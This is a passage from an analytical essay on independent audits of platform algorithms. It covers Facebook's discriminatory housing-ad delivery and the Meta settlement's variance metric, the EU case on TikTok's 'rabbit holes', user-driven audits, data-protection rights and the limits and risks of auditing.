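Cost is one objection to these reforms. At least 25 services already need annual audits, and even small tests of a feed can take months of work. The largest platforms can afford to pay, and under the DSA the Commission already charges them a supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. But companies may fight such charges, as Meta is doing in a separate case over how Ofcom calculates its fees.

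Oversight bodies can be captured too. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty in the US, partly because former employees of the accounting board had given it confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. Accreditation could also favour the big accounting firms, which are good at paperwork, over small groups that are better at testing feeds. An exam requiring applicants to find a known fault in a simulated feed would reduce that risk.

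Political control is harder to prevent. ECAT belongs to the Commission, which also makes policy, and PEReN answers to French ministers. A government that chose the auditors could target platforms whose users criticise it, or protect companies it likes. The US investigations of Media Matters, which judges blocked as probable retaliation, show that this danger is real. Assigning auditors at random limits the influence of politicians as well as companies. Fixed terms for board members and published methods would also help.

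Some laws already give regulators more control over paid audits. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can appoint an outside expert to report on a company, or approve the company's choice, and the company has to pay. The DSA lets the Commission appoint its own experts and auditors to help monitor a platform. X has promised an outside audit of its new arrangements for researchers, and the Commission could have its appointees check that audit.

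## Do outside audits shift power from platforms to users?

Supporters hope outside audits will give users more power over platforms. That power consists of several abilities, and an audit can strengthen one without affecting the others.

| Ability | What an outside audit adds | What the platform keeps as data controller |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system does | A record of what it showed certain accounts or volunteers | Full logs, live settings and its own experiments |
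| Proving it to others | A method that other people can repeat | The records that could settle a dispute about cause or scale |
| Forcing a change | Evidence for journalists, courts and regulators | The decision, unless a court or regulator overrules it |
| Choosing differently | Tests of the platform's controls, and sometimes tools or workarounds | The menu of options and the stock of posts it sends to each device |

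Audits mostly improve public knowledge, and individual users learn little from them about their own case. Someone looking for a flat can learn from an audit that Facebook showed housing advertisements more often to some racial groups than to others, but not which flats they missed.

Proof is harder to get without the company's records. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies US housing cases by how much of the evidence was accessible. All three cases with full access succeeded, while of the five with no access, two failed and three were unresolved. Access probably helps, but judges also tend to dismiss weak cases before the company has to hand anything over, so some cases may have lacked access because they were weak.

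### Facebook's housing advertisements

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, placed housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". US law forbids racial discrimination in housing advertisements, but Facebook ran them. The company promised to catch such advertisements in future. A year later, ProPublica found that it could still exclude African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

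In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups and agreed to stop housing advertisers from selecting audiences by age, gender and some kinds of location. Later that month, the US housing department, HUD, accused the company of breaking the Fair Housing Act. HUD objected to the choices Facebook offered advertisers and to how Facebook's software then decided who saw each advertisement. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the software discriminated.

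The evidence came the next month in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers spent more than $8,500 on advertisements that had the same target audience but different content or budgets. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

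The researchers also tested whether the skew came from users' reactions. They made pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but software could read the image. Facebook still showed stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences. Its software must therefore have been analyzing the pictures before any user could react to them.

ProPublica then worked with researchers from Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn to test the system Facebook had introduced after the 2019 settlement, and found that ad delivery was still skewed. In June 2022, Meta, formerly Facebook, settled a lawsuit by the US Justice Department. It denied wrongdoing, as Reuters (2022) reported, but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to drop a tool that found people similar to a group the advertiser had chosen, and to build a fairer delivery system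 under court supervision.

The audits were only part of the reason for this. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* credits HUD's investigation and doesn't mention outside research. HUD had made its accusation before Ali and colleagues published their results, so their paper can't have prompted it. But ProPublica had made the problem public, and the academics made Facebook's "no evidence" reply much harder to defend. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) adds that earlier audits helped to shape official guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies online. Outside tests revealed the problem and provided some of the proof, but it took government action to make Meta accept a court's supervision of its software, which six years of articles and research hadn't done.

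### What the settlement changed

Under the settlement, Meta compares the people who see a housing advertisement with those who were eligible to see it. For each racial group, or each gender, it takes the group's share of the times Facebook displayed the advertisement and the share it would have had if delivery had matched the eligible audience. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

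If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive 40% of the displays, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When the variance is high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more of the underserved group. Among housing advertisements displayed at least 1,000 times, 81% must have a variance within 10% for race, and 91.7% must have one within 10% for gender.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system from outside by running 36 pairs of real advertisements for things like golf and hair products. They labelled only one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

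The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the advertisements that ran with the system on, which assumes that the system works. That makes the exact figures less reliable but doesn't weaken the main finding, because advertisements with opposite stereotypes reached similar audiences.

With the system on, however, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. The researchers did six runs of the hair-product advertisement, which would normally go mostly to Black women. In four of those runs, the result was more equal, but both of the groups they compared saw less of the advertisement.

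Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the settlement. It counts displays rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives large and small advertisements equal weight. In a sample of political advertisements from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of displays, so Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving most displays unadjusted. The study doesn't show that Meta has done this.

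Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, which the settlement doesn't cover. The hair-product advertisement shows how little this achieved:

| Label on the same advertisement | Share of displays that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| Housing (legally required) | 43–44% |

The system worked where a court could enforce it but barely worked where Meta had set its own terms, though this test used only one advertisement and three audiences.

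The legal pressure may not last. The Department of Justice said in 2023 that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) reports that HUD has proposed withdrawing its rule on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court has accepted this principle in housing cases, so it would survive the rule's withdrawal. But output audits depend on it, because it is much easier for them to measure unequal results than to prove intent.

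### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

In November 2023, Amnesty International published the results of tests using TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok in February 2024, partly over such "rabbit holes".

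In November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials called this the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. According to the Commission, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok disputes the findings.

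Amnesty's work came first, but it may not deserve all the credit, because the Commission could also read TikTok's own risk assessments. According to Martin, TikTok had identified some of the problems in those assessments, and investigators concluded that it hadn't analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. Sock puppets can show that a feed gets darker, but TikTok's legal duty concerns what it knew about that and whether it studied the risk, which sock puppets can't show. Amnesty's tests could give the Commission a reason to look, but the case seems to depend heavily on documents that only a regulator can demand.

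The case hasn't yet given users any new control over their feeds. American teenagers got some through a legal settlement in August 2026, when Meta resolved claims that it had addicted and harmed children. The company will pay up to $17.1 billion (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (Stonelake, 2026) lists the changes to its products, which include a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and the option of a chronological feed. Stonelake, a former Meta director who has sued the company, notes that Meta settled after years of litigation and with a federal trial under way. Outside research may have helped the states build their case, but the threat of a verdict is the more obvious reason for the settlement.

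### When nobody listens

An early investigation by Tracking Exposed, which later became AI Forensics, found that Facebook put the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* in people's feeds regardless of their politics or behaviour. The group suspected that Facebook had a secret list of trusted publishers. Tracking Exposed's founder, Agosti, writes that the finding attracted little attention.

A 2021 book by two journalists reported that Facebook assigned publishers secret quality scores and increased the scores' influence on the feed after the 2020 US election. Agosti takes this as confirmation. The book shows that such scores existed, but not that they explained what Italian users had seen years earlier. Only Facebook employees could have settled that question, and the audit gave them no reason to answer it.

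Platforms can also reject a result. When Mozilla reported that YouTube's feedback buttons had little effect, YouTube said the study didn't take into account how its systems work, and that it didn't want the buttons to filter out whole topics. Mozilla conceded that the second point has some merit, but outsiders can't check the first without YouTube's data.

Tracking Exposed concluded that publishing research didn't change platforms' behaviour, and turned to the international press. In 2022, it published three reports on what TikTok was showing people in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. According to Agosti, newspapers including *The Washington Post* covered them, TikTok changed or clarified its policies each time, and six US senators wrote to its chief executive. This is the group's own account, and TikTok was under pressure from many sides during the war. Still, companies plausibly respond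 faster to damaging headlines than to academic papers. But journalists move on to other stories, and a company can easily reverse a policy change.

### The case for audits led by users

Hacohen, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, argues in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (2023) that users should do more of the auditing. Hacohen points out that many official audits depend on information from the platform being audited, even when the auditor is independent. Together, users know what they told the platform and what it showed them in return, so they can check its claims. If a platform reports that it removes only certain posts, for example, users can check that against records of what it removed from their accounts.

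Hacohen distinguishes "user-assisted" audits, in which researchers collect data from users, from "user-driven" audits, which users start and run themselves. Most of the volunteer projects in earlier sections were user-assisted, because researchers chose the questions. Users gain more power when they choose the questions, because they can investigate problems that researchers haven't thought of. In one study that Hacohen describes, users who were asked to look for bias in Google Images found more than 150 examples.

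Twitter's picture cropping is Hacohen's best case. In 2020, users noticed that when the software trimmed large pictures to fit the feed, it often kept white faces and cut out Black ones. Many people posted test pictures. Twitter had tested the software before release without noticing the problem. It ran new tests, found a modest bias towards white faces, largely stopped cropping pictures on phones, and offered a bounty to anyone who found further flaws. No court or regulator was involved. But the public could easily see and repeat the test, and Twitter lost little by showing whole pictures. A platform has much more to lose by giving up a ranking that keeps people watching.

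Other examples are weaker. A man complained on Twitter in 2019 that Apple's credit card had offered him far more credit than his wife, and others reported similar experiences. Hacohen counts this as an audit that led to an official investigation, but the investigator, New York's financial regulator, reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Hacohen also cites nearly 700 reports to the FTC about Yelp, a review site that businesses accused of manipulating its ratings. The FTC closed its inquiry without taking action. Complaints can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't show how common a problem is, because people who notice a problem are more likely to report it than people who don't.

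Hacohen thinks it nearly impossible for users to run open-ended audits, in which they pool their data and search it for unknown problems. One person's feed reveals almost nothing, so users have little reason to contribute until many others have joined. Hacohen suggests that governments subsidise such projects, or appoint bodies with a legal duty of loyalty to users. Governments might even require users to share their data. That would solve the recruitment problem, but it would take a choice away from the users it is meant to empower.

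### Using data rights together

European data protection law lets people demand their own records, and a group of people can compare what they receive. Tracking Exposed tried this with food delivery riders. Riders' apps run on phones and assign real jobs, so researchers couldn't use sock puppets. Instead, Agosti and a lawyer asked riders in a questionnaire which violations they had experienced, and used the answers to decide what to investigate. The European Trade Union Institute later published a report on how workers can use their data protection rights.

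In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court largely sided with drivers who wanted Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose data and explain automated decisions about them. The drivers relied partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

The same argument is harder to make about a feed because, unlike losing a job, seeing a single recommended video is seldom serious, though seeing thousands might be. Agosti's group helped to plan a case arguing that the pornography site Pornhub breaks Article 22 by profiling its users, which was still under way in 2023. Even a win on access would leave a practical problem, because companies' files often omit the items a person saw but ignored.

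Users can also act together. Hacohen mentions "data strikes", in which people stop supplying data, and "data poisoning", in which they supply misleading data. Both need many participants to have any effect, and poisoning would also spoil the auditors' data.

### Feeds that users can re-order

People who dislike what an audit reveals could replace the ranking themselves. The re-ranking experiment on X showed that a browser extension can do this without the company's help. Tracking Exposed had already built YouChoose, a tool that replaced YouTube's recommendations with others inside the user's browser. It remained a prototype because the group found it hard to get the tool to users.

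YouChoose also shows how easily a tool can give power to someone other than the user. It let video creators choose what viewers would see next. That took a decision away from YouTube, but a creator may have as much interest as YouTube in keeping people watching.

Such tools can only reorder what the platform sends, and they don't work in phone apps. Bluesky, a newer social network, avoids both problems by letting users subscribe to feeds that other people have built, but most people use platforms that don't offer this.

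Turning off the algorithm can also come too late to undo its influence, since people on X who did so kept following the accounts it had led them to follow. To reverse this, a user would need to know which accounts the algorithm had introduced, and X has that record.

The remedy from the Kyrgyz audit of YouTube, letting a child use the family phone, gives parents a more modest kind of choice. They can do it without YouTube's permission or any technical skill, but YouTube hasn't changed anything, and the families have to do the work.

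### Does the power go to researchers instead?

In the housing case, Meta's compliance data went to the government and a consultancy, while Facebook users got a system they couldn't see or adjust. Researchers also benefit from audits, since they choose the questions and build careers on the answers. *Empire Amplifier* acknowledges that its researchers had more power to speak than the Kyrgyz parents whose worries they studied.

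The best reply is that most people want safe products but don't want to test them, just as nobody expects passengers to inspect an aircraft. A specialist who acts for users can achieve more than users could alone. The Kyrgyz researchers, for example, started from parents' fears and tested advice that parents could use.

But the comparison with inspectors works only if the public has some control over the auditors. Users can't dismiss a university team that ignores their concerns the way voters can remove a government that regulates badly. *Empire Amplifier* suggests that the benefits are probably uneven too, because companies fix the problems that auditors find, and auditors mostly look for them in the West.

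### When an audit protects the company

A weak audit can leave users worse off by making a platform look safer than it is. Hacohen gives two examples from recruitment. HireVue advertised its software as having passed a civil rights audit, although outside reviewers questioned the audit's scope and independence. Auditors cleared another company, Pymetrics, of racial and gender bias without checking whether its games predicted how well people would do the job.

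Meta similarly presented a report on its housing advertisements as a step towards "fairness and equity" in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The report, by the consultancy Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta had met the agreed targets. Those targets didn't measure how many people saw the advertisements or what the advertisements cost. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse says it checked how Meta sampled its audiences and estimated users' race, which goes beyond checking calculations. But it ran no test advertisements, and Imana and colleagues say it had no privileged access to Meta's internal data.

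Defenders of outside audits can answer that these auditors all worked for the company, and that an independent team exposed the gaps in Meta's case. That is a good reason to have both kinds of audit, but a company can still misuse an honest result from an independent auditor. TikTok, for example, could cite the finding of no clear gap between pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli accounts as proof that it treats them equally, although the study could rule out only a very large gap.

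### Auditors collect sensitive data too

Meta doesn't report users' race, so Imana and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records, which are public and include race. They uploaded lists of 30,000 people to Meta, with personal details such as names and locations, so that Meta could match them to accounts. The researchers didn't need to see anyone's feed, but the people on the lists hadn't agreed to take part and might have wanted to keep such details out of advertising systems.

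Auditors can reply that they need less data than platforms hold and can delete it sooner. For instance, the Israeli researcher Anat Ben-David built an archive of political advertisements on Facebook from screenshots that anonymous users sent in. This method required no browser extension or list of names, and it got around Facebook's blocks on automated collection.

Anonymous screenshots work less well for studying discrimination or personalisation. They are hard to collect in large numbers, and an auditor who doesn't know who sent them can't tell whether Facebook treats groups differently. Withholding more information about volunteers protects them better but makes unequal treatment harder to detect.

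### The platform can change the system or close the door

Platforms can make an audit obsolete by changing their software and prevent the next one by blocking access. Hacohen recounts that after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook began shutting down hundreds of thousands of outside apps that used its data, and other companies followed. Platforms can also undo voluntary reforms just as easily. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off the team that had studied its picture cropping.

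A change in the software is sometimes a setback for auditors, but it may also be what they wanted. They don't always need the company's cooperation. Imana and colleagues used only tools that any advertiser can use, and Meta can't easily withdraw those without hurting its own business, so other researchers can repeat the test to see whether the improvement lasts.

That protects audits of advertising much better than audits of feeds, which require volunteers or test accounts that the platform can ban. Repeating a test can only show that a platform has reversed a reform. Someone with legal authority still has to restore it, as the European Commission did, at least formally, for researchers' access when it fined X.

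### Auditors with an agenda

People who dislike a platform have a motive to find fault with it, and a selective audit can mislead the public even if everything it reports is true. X made this complaint about Media Matters' screenshots of advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Politics also affects how people react to the results. HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026) describes how right-wing groups in Europe and the United States attack the Digital Services Act as a censorship law. These groups are unlikely to trust audits that regulators use to enforce it.

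Hostile auditors can still be right, and they may look harder than neutral ones. ProPublica, for example, wanted to expose wrongdoing and found some. If auditors publish their data, as Ali et al. and Imana et al. did, readers can judge their methods instead of their motives.

Open data can't correct a one-sided choice of subject, though. Even a careful group that tests only whether X favours the right will never find a case where it favours the left. The best protection is for groups with different politics to test the same platform with the same method, and to agree beforehand on what would count as bias.
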